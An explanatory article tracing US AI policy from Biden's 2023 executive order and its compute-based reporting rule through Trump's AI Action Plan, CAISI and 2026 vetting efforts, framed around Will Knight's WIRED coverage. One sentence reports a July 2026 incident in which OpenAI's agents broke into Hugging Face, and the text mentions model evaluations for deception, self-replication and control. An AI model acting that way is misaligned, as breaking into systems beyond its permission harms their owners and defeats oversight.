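# Will Knight's coverage of US AI policy from Biden's executive order to Trump's AI Action Plan

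## Will Knight and the executive order of October 2023

Will Knight is a senior writer at the technology magazine WIRED and has covered artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade. From late 2023 to mid-2025, he covered US AI policy as it changed direction from one president to the next. On October 30, 2023, Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required developers of the largest AI models to report on their work to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that July his administration published the AI Action Plan, which recommended more than 90 federal actions. Both administrations weighed their rules against competition with China, whose AI industry Knight had followed for years.

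### From New Scientist to WIRED

Knight went from college to the technology team at New Scientist, a British science weekly. In an interview for the Carnegie Council's *Tales from the Hype Beat* (2023), he recalled that AI was then in one of its "winters", a period of low expectations. He remembered buying a university textbook with one small chapter on neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots. Machine learning, in which software improves at a task by learning from data, was beginning to change spam filtering, but he thought of the field as a bit of a backwater.

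Knight moved to MIT Technology Review in 2008 and became its senior editor for AI, according to his author profile there. A biography from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI lists his subjects at the magazine as fundamental advances in AI and China's AI boom. He first traveled to China in 2015 to write about robotics and left determined to learn some Chinese before returning, he recalled in a profile by Chineasy, a company that teaches the language. In a July 2019 article, he presented a self-riding bicycle as evidence of China's growing skill in AI chips. He writes the AI Lab newsletter at WIRED, and the press directory VC Sheet lists another, Fast Forward.

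The Carnegie Council interview came out on October 26, 2023, four days before the signing, so it records what Knight expected of US regulation before he could read the order. He told the host, Arthur Holland Michel, that he divides his time between how the technology works and where it matters most, which for him usually means the power of particular companies, international relations and the rights of individuals.

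Knight believed AI hype arises when a machine does one hard thing and people see a general mind in it, missing its limitations. He had interviewed Garry Kasparov and the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess, and he recognized the same reaction in the response to ChatGPT. He thought it was stronger this time because conversation depends on our imagining an intelligence on the other side. He also acknowledged the progress, saying that the past year "blew everybody's socks off" because more data and computing had produced abilities that researchers had not known how to build. He suspected that human-level intelligence would need more than scale. He was judging the models of 2023, and later models are far more capable.

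He was blunter about regulation, saying that much of it "just feels like theater". He argued that the government would not want to slow the industry down when officials saw AI as a large economic and military advantage, experts kept telling them it was a generational shift, and rich companies were lobbying to preempt rules. As an example, he pointed to self-driving cars, which Washington had been very reluctant to regulate. He also objected to companies that called for a national register of powerful models while refusing to reveal how their own worked. He found Washington's hawkishness on China alarming and worried that a race to adopt military AI could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

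### The legal footing of the order

An executive order binds the executive branch. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, written for the Congressional Research Service, that an order carries the force of law only where the president draws on a power that the Constitution grants or Congress has delegated. Congress can nullify an order that rests on delegated power, and a later president can generally revoke one at will. An order also cannot supply money, and Biden's closes with a standard clause that makes its implementation "subject to the availability of appropriations".

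Most of the order gives federal agencies tasks and deadlines, on subjects from visas to housing. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, a guide for the legal publication Lawfare, count eight guiding principles and note that section 4, on safety and security, is the longest. A president needs little outside authority to direct his own departments, but section 4.2 applied to private companies, so Biden needed a statute to authorize it.

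Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defense. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The AI Executive Order*, traces the act to the Korean War, when the Truman administration wanted powers like those that had lapsed after the Second World War. Every major power in the act depends on its definition of "national defense", which Congress has made broad enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Section 4.2 of the order was evidently drafted with that definition in mind, since its stated purpose is to ensure the continuous availability of safe and reliable AI, "including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure".

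### What section 4.2 required

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if the finished product has safeguards.

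Nobody can measure most of that before training begins, so the order also set thresholds to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. These were based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Who had to report | Interim threshold | What they had to report | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of AI models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training | Training activities, custody of the model's weights, safety test results | Defense Production Act |
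| Developers of models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same | Defense Production Act |
| Anyone acquiring, developing or possessing a large computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second at the theoretical maximum, in one data center, with links of over 100 gigabits per second | Existence, location and total computing power | Defense Production Act |
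| US cloud providers with foreign customers | A training run of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of that size | The customer's identity and the existence of the run | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |

A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Morrison Foerster cite Nvidia's figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second for one H100, then its leading AI chip. At that rate, the cluster would need about 50,000 H100s. The firm also compares the general threshold with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, about 1/318 of the threshold. A biology model trained with the same amount of compute would have used about three times the threshold for such models.

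A Biden administration official said at a briefing that existing models would fall below the general threshold but that the next generation of leading models probably would not. Time magazine reported the remark, and the law firm Morrison Foerster repeated it. The firm's lawyers expected some companies to build models just under the threshold, much as Nvidia had designed chips to stay below the limits in US export controls.

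The order's computing thresholds don't quite match its definition of dual-use foundation models. The thresholds don't measure dangerous abilities, yet the reporting requirements cover only dual-use foundation models. Morrison Foerster thinks the likely explanation is that any model over the threshold counts as dual-use. This works well enough for the largest general models but is less convincing for biology, where a developer could use 10^23 operations to train a model with fewer than ten billion parameters, which is too small to meet the definition.

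The reports had three parts. Companies had to describe their current and planned training and the physical and digital security around it. They had to state who owned and held the model weights (the parameters, which let anyone who steals them run the model) and how they protected them. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and describe any steps taken in response.

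The tests were supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards and measurement methods. NIST had 270 days to produce the guidance, but Commerce had to begin collecting reports within 90. Until the guidance was ready, companies were to report the results of any tests they had already done related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of AI to influence events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run tests, and it did not allow the government to stop a release because of the results.

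The duty on cloud providers had a separate legal basis, an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations, which would not bind anyone until the department finalized them. Under Section 4.2, which does not name any country, US providers would have to report when a foreign person used their machines for a large training run that might produce a model useful for cyberattacks. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to give the same information to the US provider, and a further proposal, due within 180 days, would require them to verify their customers' identities.

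### Approval or information

When Biden signed the order, he described it as stronger than it was. In his *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he said companies would have to "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before release, and would share "rigorous independent test results". The order does not make proof of safety a condition of release or require outsiders to do the testing.

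Republicans in Congress took the stronger version seriously. At a House hearing in December 2023, the committee chair Cathy McMorris Rodgers said the provision "moves us into a permission based approval process", according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Saif Khan, an adviser at the Commerce Department, answered that it was "really just an information gathering exercise". Khan was right about the wording. McMorris Rodgers' claim that the scope was very broad had better grounds, because the definition covers risks to health, the economy and security.

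The complaint about the statute is harder to dismiss. Senator Mike Rounds said his party accepted Biden's good intentions but wanted legislation, and asked people to remember what the act was designed for. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, later made the legal argument that the act exists to boost production of, stockpile and prioritize tangible goods, and that compulsory disclosure about software has little to do with those purposes. The broad definition of national defense supports Biden on subject matter, but it doesn't settle whether Congress meant the act to support a standing system of reports from AI developers. Biden himself said at the signing, "we still need Congress to act".

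Knight's forecast four days earlier was about half right. He had expected nothing very meaningful and had said that Washington was asking companies for voluntary promises, but Section 4.2 was compulsory. However, it left companies free to build and release what they liked, and it applied to few or no models then on the market, which is consistent with his argument that the government wanted the industry to take off. It also did little to address his complaint about secrecy, since the reports went to federal officials and the order gave the public no right to see them.

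### NIST and the AI Safety Institute

Besides red-teaming work, Section 4.1 of the order directed NIST to extend its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organizations that build or use AI, to generative AI. NIST was also to adapt its advice on secure software and begin creating benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. All of this was guidance, and the section doesn't mention a new institute.

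Two days after the signing, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a US AI Safety Institute at the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. *US to launch its own AI safety institute* (Sandle and Shepardson, Reuters, 2023) reports that she told academics and industry figures in the audience that she would be calling on many of them. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), placed the institute inside NIST and tasked it with evaluating the most advanced models. The institute would also help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, provide test environments for researchers, and work with its British counterpart. The announcement mentions no power to demand access to a model. Raimondo later named Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to NIST's bulletin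 *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

The institute had no enforcement powers, so it depended on money and on the goodwill of the companies it studied. Members of the House science committee soon complained in a letter that NIST meant to award grants through the institute without enough transparency. In an interview carried by The Post-Journal (2024), a NIST representative replied that the agency was exploring a competitive process and insisted that it remained the author of whatever it issued. NIST was also assembling a consortium to assist the institute. Industry's part in it was likely to cause controversy, so the interviewer asked what members had to agree to, and the representative pointed to a template of the agreement on NIST's website.

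### WIRED's first stories

Khari Johnson, not Knight, wrote WIRED's main report on the order, *Joe Biden's Sweeping New Executive Order* (2023), which appeared on the day of the signing. Johnson devoted much of it to the government's own use of AI, covering hiring, visas and software purchases. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who had helped draft parts of the order, told him that talent was "the biggest bottleneck in the federal government".

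Johnson's account of section 4.2 was short and accurate. He explained the Defense Production Act in a clause and correctly called the provision a reporting requirement, although the president was promising proof of safety that day. He left out the thresholds, so readers could not tell that existing models would probably fall below them. He also wrote that the rule on computing clusters would help officials see which entities, including those from competing nations, had strong AI capabilities. The order gives no such reason for that rule. It explicitly addresses foreign users in the duty on cloud providers, which the story did not mention.

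The report expressed more skepticism about whether agencies would carry out their instructions. Johnson cited a Stanford Law School study that had found patchy compliance with earlier AI directives, including an order Trump signed in December 2020. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University researcher who had worked on the Biden White House's AI Bill of Rights, pointed out that the order applied to federal agencies and so did not cover state and local police, who use much of the AI in American criminal justice. He suggested that Congress could make compliance a condition of police funding.

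WIRED also ran *Joe Biden's Big AI Plan Sounds Scary—but Lacks Bite*, which argued that Congress and foreign rivals would limit the order's effect. It was right about Congress, since only legislation could have paid for the new work or protected the rules from the next president. It was also right about rivals, at least for developers who trained abroad on their own machines, where neither the reporting rule nor the duty on American cloud companies applied. Knight himself wrote about the reporting requirement in January 2024, as Commerce's 90-day deadline approached.

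## The rule that AI companies report their largest models, 2024 to 2026

### Knight's story of January 26, 2024

WIRED published Knight's story two days before the Commerce Department's deadline, under the headline *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government When They Start New AI Projects*. Knight wrote that ChatGPT had surprised Washington and that the reporting requirement should give officials advance notice of the next breakthrough. He suggested the government might be the first to know when OpenAI began work on GPT-5, the successor to its best model at the time.

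Knight was reporting remarks that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had made that day at a Hoover Institution event in Washington. She said the administration was using the Defense Production Act to conduct a survey that would require companies to tell it "every time they train a new large language model" and to share their safety results for review.

That was too broad, since the order's general threshold was 10^26 operations. Knight gave this figure and noted that OpenAI and Google had not disclosed the training compute of GPT-4 and Gemini. He also cited a Congressional Research Service report that put GPT-4 slightly below the threshold. He expressed the threshold in "flops", which here means total operations but can also mean operations per second.

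Knight wrote that companies would have to disclose how much computing power they used, who owned the data fed to the model, and how they had tested its safety. The second item is a mistake. The order required companies to report who owned and held the model's weights, not who owned the training data. Disclosing data ownership would have been much more contentious for companies facing copyright lawsuits.

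Knight noted that Raimondo had not said when the requirement would take effect or what the government might do with the information. He thought the requirement could start as early as the following week. Raimondo also confirmed that cloud providers would have to report large training runs by foreign customers.

Two of the experts Knight quoted supported the requirement. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, thought it reasonable for the government to know what companies were doing when their chief executives were predicting superintelligence within a few years. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause on the largest training runs, considered the requirement an important step but wanted Congress to go much further. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, saw a practical difficulty, since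 a model can be dangerous without crossing a compute threshold.

### How other outlets repeated the story

The law firm Akin repeated the mistake about data ownership in a summary published the same day, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). Two days later, SiliconANGLE's *Biden Administration to implement new AI regulations on tech companies* (2024) credited WIRED but wrongly described the duty to report test results as a duty to run tests. BigDATAwire's *AI Companies Will Be Required to Report Safety Tests to U.S. Government* (2024) extended the requirement to "all developers of major AI systems".

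Officials encouraged the stronger reading. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told the Associated Press that the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar". The order set no such bar, and the AP also reported that companies did not yet have to test their models against a common standard, which NIST was still developing.

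### From a survey to a proposed rule

The requirement was closer than Knight thought when his story appeared. On January 26, the day Raimondo spoke, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), better known for export controls, issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.

A survey collects answers once. To be told about each new project, as Knight's headline promised, the government needed a standing duty. BIS proposed one on September 11, 2024, in the Federal Register, as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The procedure had several steps:

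- Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months.
- BIS would reply with questions about training, security, ownership of the weights and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
- If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to revise them. It would have seven days to answer any requests for clarification.
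- A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop writing.

Because of the six-month window, a company planning in April to begin a large run in September would have had to tell the government before training started. The rule applied to individuals and universities as well as businesses, and to the foreign branches of American companies. BIS left biology models, which had a lower threshold, to a separate survey. It also proposed to count only clusters with links faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in the order.

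BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that "all or virtually all models in use" had been trained with less compute than the model threshold. It estimated that reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. By law, the bureau would have to keep the answers confidential unless the president decided that withholding them would harm national defense.

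The public had until October 11 to comment. The law firm Hinckley Allen told clients in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* to expect a final rule within months, and warned of civil and criminal penalties for companies that failed to comply. BIS had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Criticism of the statute's use, which Senator Rounds and the Mercatus Center had already raised, intensified as the deadline approached. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Politico that the Defense Production Act "is about production," not restriction. He objected to using it to begin regulating AI and computation broadly.

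BIS gave its fullest answer in the proposed rule. The act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. BIS argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI models and would need more powerful ones to stay competitive. BIS said the government therefore needed to know how many companies could build such models, in case it had to stimulate production. BIS said the government also needed to know about safety tests, because an unreliable model could cause accidents in military equipment, and about security, because an enemy could disable or manipulate a model the armed forces depended on.

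This answers Thierer's objection fairly well. The rule did not restrict training or release, and counting producers is an ordinary use of the act. BIS had long used it to survey industries, usually about employment, supply chains, finances and research.

The argument is weaker for some of the test results that companies had to report. BIS wanted to know whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, partly, it said, because the answer would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counteract such dangers. That is an indirect justification for a question about public safety. The standing duty was also harder to defend than the survey, because quarterly reports with no end date look more like supervision than a study of an industry. Congress could have settled the matter with a short statute but did not pass one, and Trump revoked the order before any court ruled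 on the issue.

### A worked example of the threshold

In July 2024, between the survey and the proposed rule, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

A common rule of thumb gives the training compute. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly six operations per parameter per token:

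6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is 38% of the threshold, so Meta would not have had to report the run. To reach the threshold, it would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens, or a model of more than a trillion parameters on the same amount of text.

BIS's proposed rule counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations even when a chip performs them as a single step, because a company that counted each pair as one would have halved its total. The rule also counts compute used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, later stages in which developers shape a model's behavior. The estimate for Llama leaves out these stages, but they would have put the model over the reporting threshold only if they had used more compute than the initial training.

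### The repeal

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In another order three days later, he told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his new policy of removing barriers to AI. BIS never finished the reporting rule. The repeal ended the instruction to collect reports, but it did not change the Defense Production Act or the 2012 order that delegated the president's information-gathering powers to Commerce.

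Knight mentioned the repeal as background in a March 2025 story about new instructions to researchers working with the AI Safety Institute. By then, no rule required the advance notice he had described in January 2024. The misunderstanding about compulsory tests persisted into spring 2026, when Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* said Biden's order had asked developers to perform safety evaluations.

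### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California was the first state to fill part of the gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations, and sets its strictest requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

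New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives companies only 72 hours to report incidents and was due to take effect in January 2027. Also in December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

California's law does more than Biden's order did to address the secrecy Knight complained of in 2023, because it requires companies to publish much of what they disclose. But it gives less early warning, because companies don't have to announce planned training runs and the public report comes out with the finished model. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which may give officials some notice before a release.

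### The White House returns to vetting models

By spring 2026, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns, and new models could find security flaws in software extremely quickly. The Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's order, was now weighing a stronger one that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release, according to Axios, citing the New York Times. Some officials preferred to let the government see new models first without the power to block them. White House staff briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans, and people at leading AI companies told Axios they were cooperating, partly to avoid harsher measures.

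The order that Trump signed in early June was close to the milder version. It asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's Scientific American article *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Congress had its own bill, the Obernolte-Trahan AI Act, which the newsletter Transformer praised in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* while doubting its chances.

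In late July, it was unclear which models would count as frontier models and whether the White House's review would really be voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). The White House met its own deadline of August 1 but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). A day later, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework would test models' hacking capabilities. The White House had still not released it on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

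Biden required companies to describe their work but did not give the government access to their models, whereas Trump's order asks for access and lets each company decide whether to grant it. Officials can learn more about what a model can do from access than from a company's account of its own tests, which may leave things out. But the review takes place in the last month before release, much later than the notice BIS had wanted, and outsiders cannot judge how thorough it is while the framework remains secret.

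### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. The figures cast doubt on the rule's threshold. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who had proposed that companies set shared limits based partly on how well their models predict text, and not cross each one until they could adequately understand and monitor their AI.

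The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The statement includes the qualifier "most", however, and another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it was consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

If BIS had finished its rule and left the threshold at 10^26, Anthropic would not have had to report most of those training runs. Hammond's warning in Knight's story had proved correct. The government would still have had some information, because the rule also covered large computing clusters, whatever their owners trained on them. BIS could also have sent questions to a company with a single run above the threshold, possibly about its smaller models too. Biden had also ordered Commerce to update the thresholds, so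 the 10^26 figure could have changed.

McCandlish wants to lower the 10^26 threshold. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that much compute. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. He also said that because the rules relied on the higher threshold, they did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

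Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but better algorithms will keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. McCandlish therefore argued that regulators should also consider what models can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research. Those measures would catch a capable model trained with little compute, but they can't fully replace a threshold for the purpose Knight described. A company can estimate a training run's compute while planning it, but nobody can test the model until it is at least partly trained.

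## The safety institute and the AI Action Plan, 2025

### New instructions for researchers

NIST's AI Safety Institute survived the repeal of Biden's order. Knight reported on how its work was changing in *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models*, published in WIRED on March 14, 2025.

His subject was a contract. Each member of the institute's consortium signs a cooperative research and development agreement. NIST sent members an updated version in early March, and Knight's story described these changes:

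| Subject | What NIST changed |
|---|---|
| Skills expected of members | Deleted "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" |
| Discriminatory models | Dropped its encouragement of work to find and fix model behavior that discriminates by gender, race, age or wealth |
| Origin of content | Deleted the development of tools for authenticating content, tracing where it came from and labeling synthetic content |
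| Ideological bias | Added a request to prioritize reducing it, "to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness" |
| America's position | Added a request that one working group develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position" |

The agreement covered joint research and did not govern the models companies sold. The headline was slightly stronger than the document, which called for researchers to prioritize reducing bias but did not require anyone to remove it from a particular model.

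One researcher who had worked with the institute asked Knight what it even means for humans to flourish. The phrase came from Trump's executive order of January 23, 2025, which made it US policy to sustain American dominance in AI "to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security," as quoted by Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) of the law firm Latham & Watkins. In the same order, the administration justified the change by arguing that America could keep its lead only by developing systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas," but it did not define ideological bias. The White House did not immediately respond to WIRED's request for comment.

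Knight wrote that it was unclear whether David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, or anyone else at the White House had helped set the new agenda. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit EleutherAI and was the only researcher he quoted by name, thought the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". She was not surprised that the institute had needed to rewrite its plan to survive. The shared wording supports her view that the language came from the White House, but NIST staff could have taken it from a published order without being told to.

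Most of the alarm in the story comes from one unnamed researcher at a partner organization, who feared reprisals. The researcher predicted that AI would be unfair, discriminatory and unsafe, and that algorithms discriminating by income or other demographics could go unchecked. The fear about unchecked algorithms has some basis, since the deletions meant NIST no longer asked its partners to look for such discrimination. The broader prediction was about commercial products, which the agreement did not govern, and Knight cautioned that the new wording might not change much of the research. Four weeks later, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive on bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

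Some of Knight's background was wrong or loosely connected to his subject. He wrote that Biden's order had created the institute, but the order does not mention it. He also treated Trump's repeal order and the later one that contains the line about bias as one order. He wrote at length about Elon Musk's complaints about "woke" chatbots without giving evidence that Musk had influenced the agreement.

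### Staff cuts and a new name

When Knight's story appeared, the institute's future was uncertain. Vice President JD Vance had told an AI summit in Paris in February that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and the American delegation included nobody from the institute. Later that month, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Fortune (2025) concluded that the institute was "effectively done for". By mid-March NIST had lost dozens of employees, according to Knight, but the institute still existed.

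On the same day as his story, Brookings published *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), which defended the institute on commercial grounds. It argued that companies that rush untrustworthy models to market without adequate review will scare customers away. This argument suited the new administration better than an appeal to fairness, because it treated testing as a way to win the competition that Vance had described.

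In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised such standards would no longer limit innovators. The center would also represent American interests abroad against burdensome foreign regulation.

CAISI's new mission differed less from the old one than the speech suggested. It still made voluntary agreements with developers and tested their models for risks to national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The institute had studied much the same dangers under Biden. The changes largely matched the March agreement. NIST stopped using the word "safety" and dropped its work on fairness, but it kept testing for dangerous abilities under the name of security.

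### What the Action Plan contains

Trump's order of January 23 had also given his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, credits the plan to Sacks, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The White House released the plan on July 23, 2025.

It has three parts, which the authors call pillars:

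- The pillar on innovation covers regulation, ideological bias, the use of AI in government and the workplace, and research, including research on how to evaluate and control models.
- The pillar on infrastructure covers permits for data centers, the electricity grid, chip factories, training for electricians and other skilled workers, and cybersecurity.
- The pillar on diplomacy and security covers exports of American AI, export controls, and the risks that advanced models pose to national security.

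Rubin and colleagues point out that the plan is not formally binding. An agency has to act on each recommendation within its existing powers, or the president has to order it to. Trump signed three executive orders on the day of the launch, covering ideological bias, data center permits and AI exports.

#### State laws and federal enforcement

Earlier that month, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation from Trump's tax bill, according to FedScoop. The plan pursued part of the ban's aim through federal funding. Agencies with discretionary funds for AI were to consider a state's regulatory climate and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934.

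Tech Policy Press called this a "soft moratorium". The description is partly fair, but a state could keep its law if it was willing to risk losing the money. The AI Action Plan also said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. It did not explain how to tell a prudent law from a burdensome one, so the threat depended on each agency's discretion. California passed SB 53 two months later.

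The plan also told the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to review investigations begun under Biden and to reconsider past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Verge's explainer suggested that these orders could include the commission's ban on facial recognition at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system had allegedly misidentified customers as shoplifters.

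#### Ideological bias and government purchasing

The AI Action Plan called for AI to "pursue objective truth rather than social engineering agendas" (quoted in *ConsistencyAI*, 2025). To that end, it recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. It also recommended that the government buy large language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are objective and "free from top-down ideological bias", and that CAISI test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

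Trump carried out the second with his order on "woke AI". Michigan Public (2025) reports that it bars agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias, with DEI and critical race theory among its examples. Trump told the audience at the launch that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". The order applies to federal purchases, so a company that does not sell to the government can ignore it. Vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the instructions and specifications behind a model.

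*ConsistencyAI* shows that researchers could use the new language in ways its authors may not have expected. The benchmark tests whether chatbots give the same facts to people from different demographic groups, which is close to the fairness work that NIST had stopped requesting. The paper cites Trump's plan and order, alongside Biden's, as reasons for the research.

#### Model evaluation and security

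The AI Action Plan expresses more concern about advanced models than its reputation suggests. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, and it treats this as an obstacle to using such models in defense. It recommends a government research program on interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its output), control, and resistance to attack. It also calls for NIST and CAISI to publish guidance to help agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes.

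Under the plan, CAISI also leads the testing of frontier models for national security risks, working with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The testing depends on partnership with developers. The plan does not propose making companies submit their models or giving the government power to stop a release, and in this respect it requires less of companies than Biden's reporting requirement did.

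The AI Action Plan generally opposes rules but makes an exception for biosecurity. It calls for every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both the order and the customer. It also calls for CAISI to evaluate models for biological risks.

### WIRED's reading and its rivals

WIRED headlined its report on the plan *Trump's AI Action Plan Is a Crusade Against 'Bias'—and Regulation*. Its later article, *Trump's Anti-Bias AI Order Is Just More Bias*, argued that the administration was pressing developers to reflect the president's worldview.

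The headline's word "crusade" describes Trump's speech at the launch better than it describes the plan. He said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", but only three of the plan's more than 90 recommendations are mainly about ideology. "Regulation" fits the plan better, since the document attacks regulation from its opening pages and gives several agencies work to do on it. The headline leaves out data centers, energy and security, which make up most of the other two pillars. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' headline, *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025), was just as critical but covered more of the document.

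Several critics shared WIRED's concern about bias. Brookings compared the policy to top-down censorship, and the digital rights group EFF accused the White House of trying to "strong-arm" companies into adopting its ideology. That charge goes too far for the NIST framework, because companies use it voluntarily and can still test a model for misinformation after NIST has deleted the word. The charge fits the purchasing rule better, because a company that wants federal contracts may well prefer to adjust its main model rather than maintain a separate version for the government.

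Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025) reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that officials could use for their own ends. Trump's order gives this objection some support, because its examples of bias come from one side of American politics. Axios also noted that Missouri's attorney general had recently targeted chatbots whose answers were critical of Trump. The government is entitled to ask vendors for accurate answers, but a vendor cannot easily prove that a model is impartial on questions where the government's own idea of impartiality is disputed.

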